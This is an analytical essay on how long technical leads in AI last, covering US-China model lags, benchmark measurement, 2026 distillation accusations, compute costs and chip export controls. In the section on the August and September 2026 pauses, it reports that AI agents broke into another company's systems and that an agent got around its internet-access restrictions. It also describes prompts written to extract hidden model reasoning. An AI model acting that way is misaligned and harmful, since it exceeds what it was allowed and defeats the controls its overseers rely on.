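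The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops at once. On 26 January 2026, the best Chinese model was 9.4 months behind the earliest leading American model it had not surpassed. The next day, China's Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, and the lag fell to 5.7 months. Moonshot had presumably been working on K2.5 for a long time, so the progress was gradual even though the measured lag fell overnight. Estimates made just after a Chinese release tend to be the shortest.

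Open-weight models trail closed ones by a similar margin, since nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months and 8 points behind, on average, between January and May 2026. This overlap between Chinese and open-weight models may not last, since Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November, is available only through the company's own service, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

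Other estimates range from three to eight months. DeepSeek said in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported. The UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. The US government estimated a lag of eight months.

### Why the estimates disagree

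Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of follower. On Epoch's scores, DeepSeek's V4 was at least eight and a half months behind when it came out, a longer lag than DeepSeek itself estimated. But four days earlier Moonshot had released a better model, Kimi K2.6, which was only five or six months behind. An accurate estimate of one well-known company's lag can therefore overstate its country's lag.

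The choice of tests matters even more. scaling01 puts Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's. Kimi K3 is good at coding, and 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools to complete a job in many steps. It did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it trailed an American model that was already seven months old. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and Epoch's as a measure of general capability. That seems fair, so which lag is relevant depends on the use. The shorter one matters more to a company choosing a coding assistant, and the longer one to a government worried about scientific or military uses.

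Even on one index, the measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. In its study of open-weight models, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results to allow for uncertainty. An open model counts as level with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This generous rule produces the four-month lag. If the open model must have the higher score on the index itself, the lag is six months.

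A third method converts the 8-point gap into time. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points represent almost seven months. This is longer than the six months from the stricter rule because the frontier doesn't rise at a steady rate. Four, six and seven months are all reasonable summaries of the same data, so a change between published figures may reflect only a change of method.

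Percentages are harder to interpret than months. The Stanford survey that Fortune reported put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. The 2.7% is a difference of 39 points on a rating scale like the one used in chess, where the standard formula gives the stronger side's chance of winning:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 56%

People comparing answers from the two models would prefer the American one 56% of the time. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so subtracting 1,000 from every rating would leave that win rate unchanged but turn the 2.7% gap in ratings into more than 8%.

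Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the gap had fallen from 15% to 3%. A gap can shrink like that because the follower is catching up, but also because the tests have become too easy. Suppose the leader is always 8 points ahead on a scale like Epoch's, and the results on a test follow an S-curve with a slope of 0.08. When the leader is 4 points above the test's difficulty and the follower is 4 points below it, they score 58% and 42%, a gap of 16 percentage points. After both have improved by 36 points, they score 96% and 93%, a gap of only 3 percentage points, though the follower is still 8 points behind on the scale.

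Tests that are hard for AI systems can become much easier in under two years. Stanford HAI's 2025 report described Humanity's Last Exam as a rigorous academic test on which the best system scored 8.8%. By November 2026, according to TecAdmin, Anthropic claimed that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, though with the help of tools.

Followers may also look better than they are because they train towards the public tests. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse, relative to closed ones, on tests that developers can't see in advance. Cloutier and colleagues explain that a developer can build training exercises that closely imitate a well-known test. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on the tests they selected. This is partly because they find Anthropic's software better, so their preference isn't purely a judgement about the models.

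Finally, all of these lags are measured from release dates, and the leaders may have better models that nobody outside can test. GPT-4 had finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, according to scaling01, and the public got the similar Fable 5 only in June. If Chinese companies release their models sooner after training than the leaders do, the real lag is longer than the measured one. But such delays could by themselves explain why a lag has become shorter only if the leaders were holding models back for longer than before, and GPT-4's 218-day delay suggests they aren't.

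### New methods reopen the gap

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap between closed and open models widens and narrows in cycles. A leading company finds a new way to improve its models and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. The researchers divide the recent history of AI into three periods, each with its own method and its own tests.

In the first period, from 2022 to 2024, companies improved models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. The tests included school mathematics problems and short programming exercises. On a scale where the best model of the period scores 100, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76 and Meta's Llama 2, the first open-weight model to approach the frontier, scored 40. Meta did not pass GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, with Llama 3.1. By December, DeepSeek had almost matched GPT-4o, the last closed model of the period.

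The second period began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months later and scored only 12 points below o1 on a new set of harder tests. DeepSeek closed the remaining gap with an improved R1 in May 2025.

The third period covers agents. Cloutier and colleagues date it from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and test models on long programming jobs, web research and office tasks. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

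Counting from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023, the three closing times are about 17, 8.5 and 4.8 months, so each is roughly half the one before. Cloutier and colleagues call this trend "remarkably consistent". But three numbers in random order will be in descending order one time in six, and these three depend on the choice of models and tests. For example, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same agent tests, and open models took six months to pass it.

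Epoch's scores provide a check because they use one scale for all three periods. The last column shows how long it took an open-weight model to outscore each closed model.

| Closed model | Months to match it (Cloutier and colleagues) | Months to match it (Epoch AI's scores) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 17 | about 5 |
| o1-preview | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 | about 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 7.1 |

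On these scores, the time open models take to catch up doesn't halve, and may not have changed at all. The results differ most for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Llama 2 slightly beats on Epoch's index but loses to badly on the other tests. If the first period starts with GPT-4 instead, open models needed 16 months to catch up. The catch-up time then falls steeply in the second period, but not in the third.

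The evidence better supports the idea that new methods reopen the gap. Just before o1-preview, the best open model was 1 point behind the leader on Epoch's index. The first reasoning models increased the gap to almost 8 points, and R1 reduced it to 3. In the winter of 2025, the gap jumped again, from 4 points to almost 9, and Kimi K3 had reduced it to 5 by July 2026. The second jump is weaker evidence because it came from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro rather than Opus 4.5, the model that supposedly began the period of agents.

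Going by the last two periods, a forecaster can therefore expect followers to catch up with a new method within about four to eight months. There is much less reason to expect the closing time to halve again. If it kept halving, followers two periods from now would need only about five weeks to match a new method.

### Technical leads and market position

OpenAI lost its undisputed technical lead in February 2024, but its business kept growing. It reported 400 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2025 and 800 million that October. Its annualized revenue, a projection of current sales over a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News reported. OpenAI had lost its large gap over everyone else, but its models still led Epoch's index for most of that time and were usually within a point or two of the leader when they didn't. Its growth therefore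 differs from Nokia's good results of 2007, when sales held up after the product had fallen behind.

Anthropic's rise is a better example of market position diverging from measured capability. No Anthropic model led Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026. Over the same period, according to Cloutier and colleagues, the company was making Claude programmers' default AI coding agent. It released Claude Code to everyone in May 2025 and added more than $65 billion of annualized revenue in little over a year.

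Customers evidently valued something the tests didn't measure. Cloutier and colleagues think it was the reliability of Opus 4.5 and the quality of the software around it, while OpenAI's competing agent was cruder and the company was busy with other products, such as web browsers. A rival watching only the test scores would have ranked Anthropic third while it was winning the most profitable customers.

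Anthropic may have passed OpenAI in revenue. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was above $40 billion. But in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the figure at almost $70 billion, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was behind or for how long. Market leadership in AI looks about as unstable as technical leadership, which wasn't true of smartphones in 2008.

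A company can recover after falling well behind, as Google has. In December 2023 its Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 9 points lower than GPT-4, which was already nine months old. Google then took the lead twice in 2025, though OpenAI took it back within about three weeks each time. By July 2026, Google was behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01, who wrote that its trend "doesn't look good either". Four months later Gemini 4 Carbon was competing for first place on that index. The trend was a poor predictor because a single new model can make up for several weak ones.

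Meta lost its lead in open-weight models and hasn't regained it. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, was only 1 point behind the overall leader and more than 3 points ahead of any Chinese model. Alibaba caught up in September, and DeepSeek was 4 points ahead by the end of December. The best version of Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, scored about the same as DeepSeek's December model and almost 7 points lower than DeepSeek's R1.

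The loss looked sudden because Meta released so few large models. It led with one flagship and trailed badly with the next, but its rivals had been passing it in stages for seven months. The flagship after that, Muse Spark, was not open-weight. It was roughly level with the best Chinese models when it came out in April 2026, but by August an improved version was 2 points behind Kimi K3.

Even a company in first place has little freedom to raise its prices. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score in September at about 40% of the cost per task. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and charged 20% less per unit of text than for Fable 5.1, even though the new model was better. OpenAI set the same price for GPT-6.2 Astra the following week. Alibaba was charging less than a fifth as much for input text to Qwen4-Max, and about a ninth as much for output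 text.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up or pass it. OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026. On 18 August it said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its AI agents broke into another company's systems. In September it paused work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. According to Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, so OpenAI was not alone in slowing down in August.

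The August pause had no visible effect on the ranking. Weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and tied Anthropic for first place. But the pause was too short to be a good test. At 14 points a year, the frontier on Epoch's index moves about half a point in two weeks, and a new model's score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. A company would have to stop for two or three months before the loss showed up reliably on the index.

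The September pause seems to have set OpenAI back more at first. By November, Anthropic and Google were competing for first place on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, appeared on 17 November, about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra.

A comparison with the spring makes this less convincing. Before either pause, OpenAI also let two and a half months pass between GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and Anthropic took the lead on Epoch's index in the meantime. When the best model changes every seven weeks, any company that goes ten weeks without a new flagship is likely to lose first place, whether or not it has paused for safety. The pause may have caused the long interval in the autumn, but losing the lead during an interval that long was not unusual.

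Chinese companies didn't catch up during the pauses either. The estimate in Tom's Hardware put their lag in November at six to seven months, slightly longer than Kimi K3's in July, although the two figures come from different comparisons. This makes sense if several American companies are close together at the front. When one slows down, the others keep advancing the frontier, so the United States keeps its lead even if that company falls behind. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of how quickly China would catch up if all the American leaders stopped at once.

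## What makes leads in AI short

When a leading AI company finds a better way to train models, its rivals usually have their own version within months. They learn some of it from what the leader publishes and sells, and working out the rest gets cheaper every year.

### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and described the main idea in the announcement. OpenAI had trained the model to write out long chains of reasoning by using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Graphs in the announcement showed that results improved with more training and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI kept the details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

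DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after the release of o1-preview and released the finished model, R1, after 130 days, on 20 January 2025. By DeepSeek's measurements, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and the full version of o1 solved 79.2%.

DeepSeek also published its method. It took V3, a large model it had just finished training, and trained it further on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and the training made it more likely to reason as it had in the answers that scored above average for that problem. The score of an experimental version trained only this way rose from 15.6% to 71% on the same competition.

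Learning that this approach worked was probably the most valuable thing DeepSeek got from OpenAI. DeepSeek already had most of what else it needed. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it had described its method of comparing answers within a group, so the 130 days cover only the end of the project.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later replied in the journal *Nature* that it hadn't done so on purpose, though the web pages it trained on included answers written by OpenAI's models. Distillation may therefore have improved V3. But R1's main advance didn't depend on copying o1's answers, since o1's reasoning was hidden and other researchers soon improved small models with DeepSeek's published method, in one case for about $30.

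Stalin got the same kind of information from Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. DeepSeek already had the chips and a trained model, so in this respect AI differs from older technologies only in speed.

### Staff and downloadable models

Rivals also learn from the people they hire. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees, some of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021 and took the lead from OpenAI three years later. People move between countries too. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher its chief AI scientist.

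Hiring alone isn't enough. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited several people who had helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, reportedly offering some recruits more than $100 million. Meta's next flagship model, released in April 2026, was only about level with the best Chinese models. Hiring had the same limits in older industries.

Open-weight models have no good counterpart in those industries. A stolen blueprint of a fighter aircraft is little use to a country that can't make the parts, but anyone with enough compute can run a downloaded model without understanding how its developer made it. The tacit knowledge that Gilli and Gilli consider so hard to copy is needed only to build the next model. So no follower has to be further behind than the best open-weight model.

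Followers also build on one another. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, closely followed the design of DeepSeek's V3.

### What a follower can learn by distillation

Companies use distillation legitimately all the time, often to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes distillation as an efficient way to pass skills from a large, expensive "teacher" model to a small "student" model.

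DeepSeek's R1 paper includes a good test of how well learning from a stronger model works. DeepSeek took an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters and trained one copy by reinforcement learning, as it had trained R1. That copy solved 47% of the competition problems. Another copy, trained on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1, solved 72.6%. The small model learned much more from these examples than from its own attempts, and with less compute. DeepSeek added that going beyond AI's existing limits may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. This agrees with Gan's model, in which a follower that only copies never passes the leader.

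Imitation can also be shallow. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the models' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned its confident style. They barely improved on tasks that the training examples didn't cover, so a follower has to collect examples of each skill it wants to copy.

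*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, lists other uses for a stronger model's outputs. A developer can ask it to invent practice problems, remove errors from training data or grade the weaker model's work. Grading matters most for long tasks. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large program has been correctly translated into another programming language. Grading may also loosen the limit that copying imposes. Recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one, so the weaker model could in principle become better than its grader.

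Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of the leader's model, resembles reverse engineering in that the outputs don't reveal the leader's parameters, training code or failed experiments. But an engineer who takes a machine apart still has to understand the design and manufacture the parts, whereas a copy can be trained directly on the outputs without anyone understanding them. The leader can, however, watch for suspicious requests and close the account, while a manufacturer can't tell what a customer does with a machine after buying it.

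### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic claimed in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
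|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from technical data about the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its requests to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns the same month. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it favors restricting chip sales to China and cites distillation as a reason to do so.

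CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. CNAS compares this total with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1, and concludes that each company's share would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times as large, which is closer to one order of magnitude. But the companies' shares weren't equal, and if all exchanges were about the same length, DeepSeek collected at most 4 billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion for R1.

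The American government took up the accusations in April. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum that groups, most of them Chinese, were copying American models on an industrial scale, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. He conceded that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

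The dispute escalated sharply when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A few days later, Kratsios wrote in a post, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. CyberScoop noted that he didn't explain how the government knew. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

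Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 37 days before K3 came out. That left very little time for Fable 5 to affect the main training of K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, although MiniMax's quick change of target suggests that a company could use a new model in the last stages of training. Moonshot could also have learned from earlier versions of Claude.

China's commerce ministry made a related point in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). It said the accusations lacked evidence and did not account for how soon Chinese models appear after American ones. It also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none. In September, after three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of making distillation "the core" of their strategy, the ministry defended the practice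 more than it denied it. It called distillation a common and neutral technique, according to Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

On 30 September, OpenAI too accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI said that more than 15,000 users had used specially written prompts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It linked a core group of them to Moonshot but wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to the same group. The campaign began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3's release, so most of what OpenAI described can't have gone into K3, though it could help Moonshot's next model.

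Chinese companies have probably distilled American models on a large scale, since three American companies have described similar campaigns. How much the Chinese companies gained is unknown. Measuring it would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, and CNAS points out that no outside analyst has the model, the data or the hundreds of millions of dollars to do that. CNAS argues that such capable companies wouldn't bother with distillation if it didn't help, but even a small improvement could have justified the expense. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, all the exchanges Anthropic counted would have cost $1.5 million to $4 million.

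### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A follower could also match the leader's earlier capabilities without copying any outputs, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. Developers find better algorithms and data, and many of these improvements become common knowledge.

Suppose the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* every year and the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower. The follower can match the leader's present model once the requirement has fallen by a factor of *R*, which takes

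ln *R* / ln *g* years

| Yearly fall (*g*) | Leader has 3 times the compute | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 | 7 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16 | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |

These figures are how long the follower takes to reach the leader's current level, and the leader will have improved by then. They also show why spending more extends a lead so little. A leader that goes from 10 times the follower's compute to 100 times has spent ten times as much to double its lead time.

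Nobody knows *g* precisely. In 2020 two OpenAI researchers found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model had halved every 16 months, which makes *g* about 1.7. For language models, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate of 2.8. It comes from research by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found a halving time of eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to 14. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 3.3 halvings, so across that range it could be 17 to 47 months behind. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that *g* had reached about 4.

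Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same capability. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. Estimates based on test scores, such as the 6 and 16 in the table, tend to be higher. Developers work hard to raise test scores, and some of the gains don't carry over to other tasks. A small model distilled from a large one also appears to need very little compute, because nobody counts the large model's. Other figures measure the price of running a model rather than the compute used to train it. In the slowest estimate that Gundlach and colleagues found, prices fell by a factor of nine a year, partly because of cheaper chips and price competition.

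The follower's size also matters. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that many algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones. If so, a single value of *g* can't describe both the leader and the follower.

The formula gives lags much longer than the real ones, partly because it holds the follower's compute constant. The compute used for the largest models grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. If a follower's compute also grows fivefold a year, and *g* is 3, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would then be ln 16 / ln 15 years behind, or about 12 months. That is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate of 13 months for the American lead over China.

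The same calculation would give the observed lag of about six and a half months if the leader had only 4.3 times as much compute. Copying could explain the difference, but so could other things. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, which does nothing for the next model. Chinese companies may also have more compute than official counts show. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand.

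In older industries, falling costs often protected the leader, as in the leapfrogging model, where none of Britain's experience reached America. In AI, much of the improvement is available to everyone, so a follower's costs fall even if it does nothing. This difference would shrink if the leading companies published less and kept their methods secret.

### Spending more for a smaller advantage

Gundlach and colleagues go further and argue that in the long run even enormous spending will buy almost no advantage. They compare the best models with a "meek" model, whose developer never spends more than $1,000 on training. They measure capability by loss, which is low when a model is good at predicting the next piece of text:

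loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155)

where *C* is the compute used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The 1.7 is the part that no amount of compute can remove. Both developers benefit from better algorithms (2.8 times a year) and cheaper chips (1.4 times), but the leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. The table works out the avoidable part of the loss for each.

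| Year | Leader's spending | Follower's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0.03 |

The leader's advantage peaks after a little over three years, then shrinks because the leader has hardly any avoidable loss left while the follower still has plenty. No company could keep raising its spending at this rate for 20 years, since a single model would by then cost about as much as the world produces in a year. But if the leader slowed down, the follower would catch up faster.

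The time lag in this model never stops growing. In year 10 the follower is where the leader was in year 5.2, almost five years behind, and by year 15 it is more than seven years behind. The argument therefore holds only if the last small reductions in loss don't matter much. If they separate a model that can do useful research from one that can't, the follower is far behind in capability even though its loss is close to the leader's.

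The evidence in the paper is mixed. Models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size, the gap looked constant or growing. They also doubt that their argument holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on AI-generated data, as every leading model of 2026 is, because these models no longer learn only to predict human text.

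*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) seems to support them. It estimates that ten times as much compute now adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro. But gains on any such test have to shrink as scores approach 100%.

Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the original paper, proved this objection as a theorem in July 2026. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, a developer whose compute grows more slowly than the leader's will always catch up on that measure eventually. If the measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only when performance rises extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

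The gap between two models can shrink on one measure while growing on another. Suppose a follower makes a mistake in 1% of the steps of a task and the leader in 0.1%. Their accuracy on single steps differs by 0.9 percentage points, but the longest task they can finish without a mistake half the time is 69 steps for the follower and 693 for the leader. If both halve their error rates, the accuracy gap shrinks to 0.45 points, while the gap in task length doubles from 624 steps to about 1,250.

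The right measure depends on what the AI is used for. A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a better chess program is useful only for beating the best programs. Fogelson and colleagues apply this distinction to dangerous uses of AI. If a certain level of skill is enough to cause harm, cheap models will reach it in time, and chip restrictions can only delay them. But if attackers and defenders have to keep outdoing each other, the side with more compute can stay ahead.

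A shrinking percentage gap doesn't show that the follower is any fewer months behind, which also weakens a popular argument about the race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the fall in the gap between American and Chinese models, from 9% to 2% in 13 months, as evidence that leads don't last.

Christensen's theory of disruption also relies on products improving beyond what customers need. Experts found this in few of his cases, which is a reason to doubt that AI's customers will soon have all the capability they can use. On tasks with a clear upper limit, though, AI may reach that point much faster than disk drives did.

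### How easily customers change supplier

These causes shorten technical leads, but a leader could still keep its customers, as Nokia did for years, if changing supplier were difficult. Many businesses that use AI can switch fairly easily. Instructions to a model are mostly in ordinary language, so they work to some extent with any model. Cloud companies such as Amazon sell models from several developers, and services such as OpenRouter let a program send each request to whichever model is cheapest or best at the time.

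Companies have planned their budgets around short leads. In Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (spring 2026), business leaders said their technology departments avoided long commitments to one model so that they could switch. Executives at several Wall Street banks said they wanted to offer employees a choice of models.

Surveys suggest that businesses combine suppliers more readily than they replace them. In *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, Andreessen Horowitz (2025) reported that 37% of large companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. In *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, Menlo Ventures (2025) found that only 11% of the teams it surveyed had switched suppliers in the past year. Another 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% hadn't changed models. Both firms invest in AI companies, both samples are small, and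 the figures are more than a year old.

Customers may rarely switch suppliers even when switching is easy. If the best model changes every seven weeks, a customer who waits a month or two will often get a model just as good from its current supplier. Switching may also be getting harder as businesses move from asking single questions to using agents, because a company that has tested an agent's instructions, tools and safeguards with one model has to test them again with another.

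Nokia's customers mostly reconsidered their choice when they bought a new phone, every two or three years, while a business that already uses several AI models can move part of its work from one to another in an afternoon. Leads therefore erode faster in AI than in earlier markets, but in the same basic way. Quick switching also helps former leaders as much as newcomers. Anthropic passed OpenAI in sales to businesses after Anthropic's coding agent became popular, and within months, according to Axios, OpenAI's competing agent had closed much of the gap.

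## What could make a lead in AI last or grow

Rivals can copy an AI model's outputs and hire the people who built it, but they have to buy or rent chips, and a few American companies own most of the world's supply.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI found that the five largest American owners of AI computing power (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) increased their share of the world's total from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owned a quarter of the total at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, equivalent to about a million H100s, and their share had been falling.

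The owners rent much of this compute to other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five leading developers used in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100s) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
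| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Anthropic alone used about as much compute as all Chinese companies owned, leaving aside chips that they smuggled in or rented abroad.

The American developers' differences in compute are too small to protect any of them for long. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation of China's lag, OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic, a factor of about 1.5, amounts to less than two months of growth. Anthropic took first place on Epoch AI's index in June 2026 despite having less compute. Meta had more than 80% as much compute as Anthropic, yet its flagship model of April 2026 was only about level with the best Chinese ones. A great deal of compute seems necessary to stay at the front, but it isn't sufficient.

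Google could try to hold back its rivals by refusing to rent them chips. Its own AI laboratory used only about a third of the compute that Google owned, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. SpaceXAI's parent company rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. So far, these companies have preferred rental income to holding back their rivals. If one of them came to believe that a lead in AI was worth far more than that income, its customers could lose the compute they rent from it.

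### What export controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists conditions including testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a limit of half the quantity Nvidia ships to American customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

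Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of US-approved AI chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company also left Chinese data-center sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

The Chinese government was also limiting imports because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Financial Express reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 does calculations about as fast as an H100, so these chips would have added roughly 60% to the computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that increase equals about two months of progress, or less if the companies have added more chips since then.

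Chinese companies can also use advanced chips that never enter China, through remote access to foreign data centers. On 16 November the American government issued a rule aimed at data centers that provide this access. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* names Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand among the places where Chinese companies have found computing power for training. The president of the Chinese company Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

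The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell those chips to China. But the patterns can't show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them in another country.

The effect of the controls is hard to see in the performance of Chinese models. China's share of the world's compute fell, but the lag of its best models shrank from about seven months in November 2025 to about five in July 2026. An estimate in November 2026 put it at six or seven months. If compute alone determined the lag, it should have grown. Copying may have made up for the missing chips, or the effect may be delayed, since a shortage of chips in 2025 may not hold back models until 2026 or 2027.

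Even very successful controls might have a modest effect. If the American advantage in compute doubled from 16-fold to 32-fold, the formula implies that China's lag would grow by only about three months. Two ways of measuring the lag typically differ by at least that much.

The controls have also encouraged China to make its own chips. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of China's AI computing power, though Epoch AI cautions that this is based on the chips' rated speed, which may differ from their speed in practice.

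### Scale or secret methods

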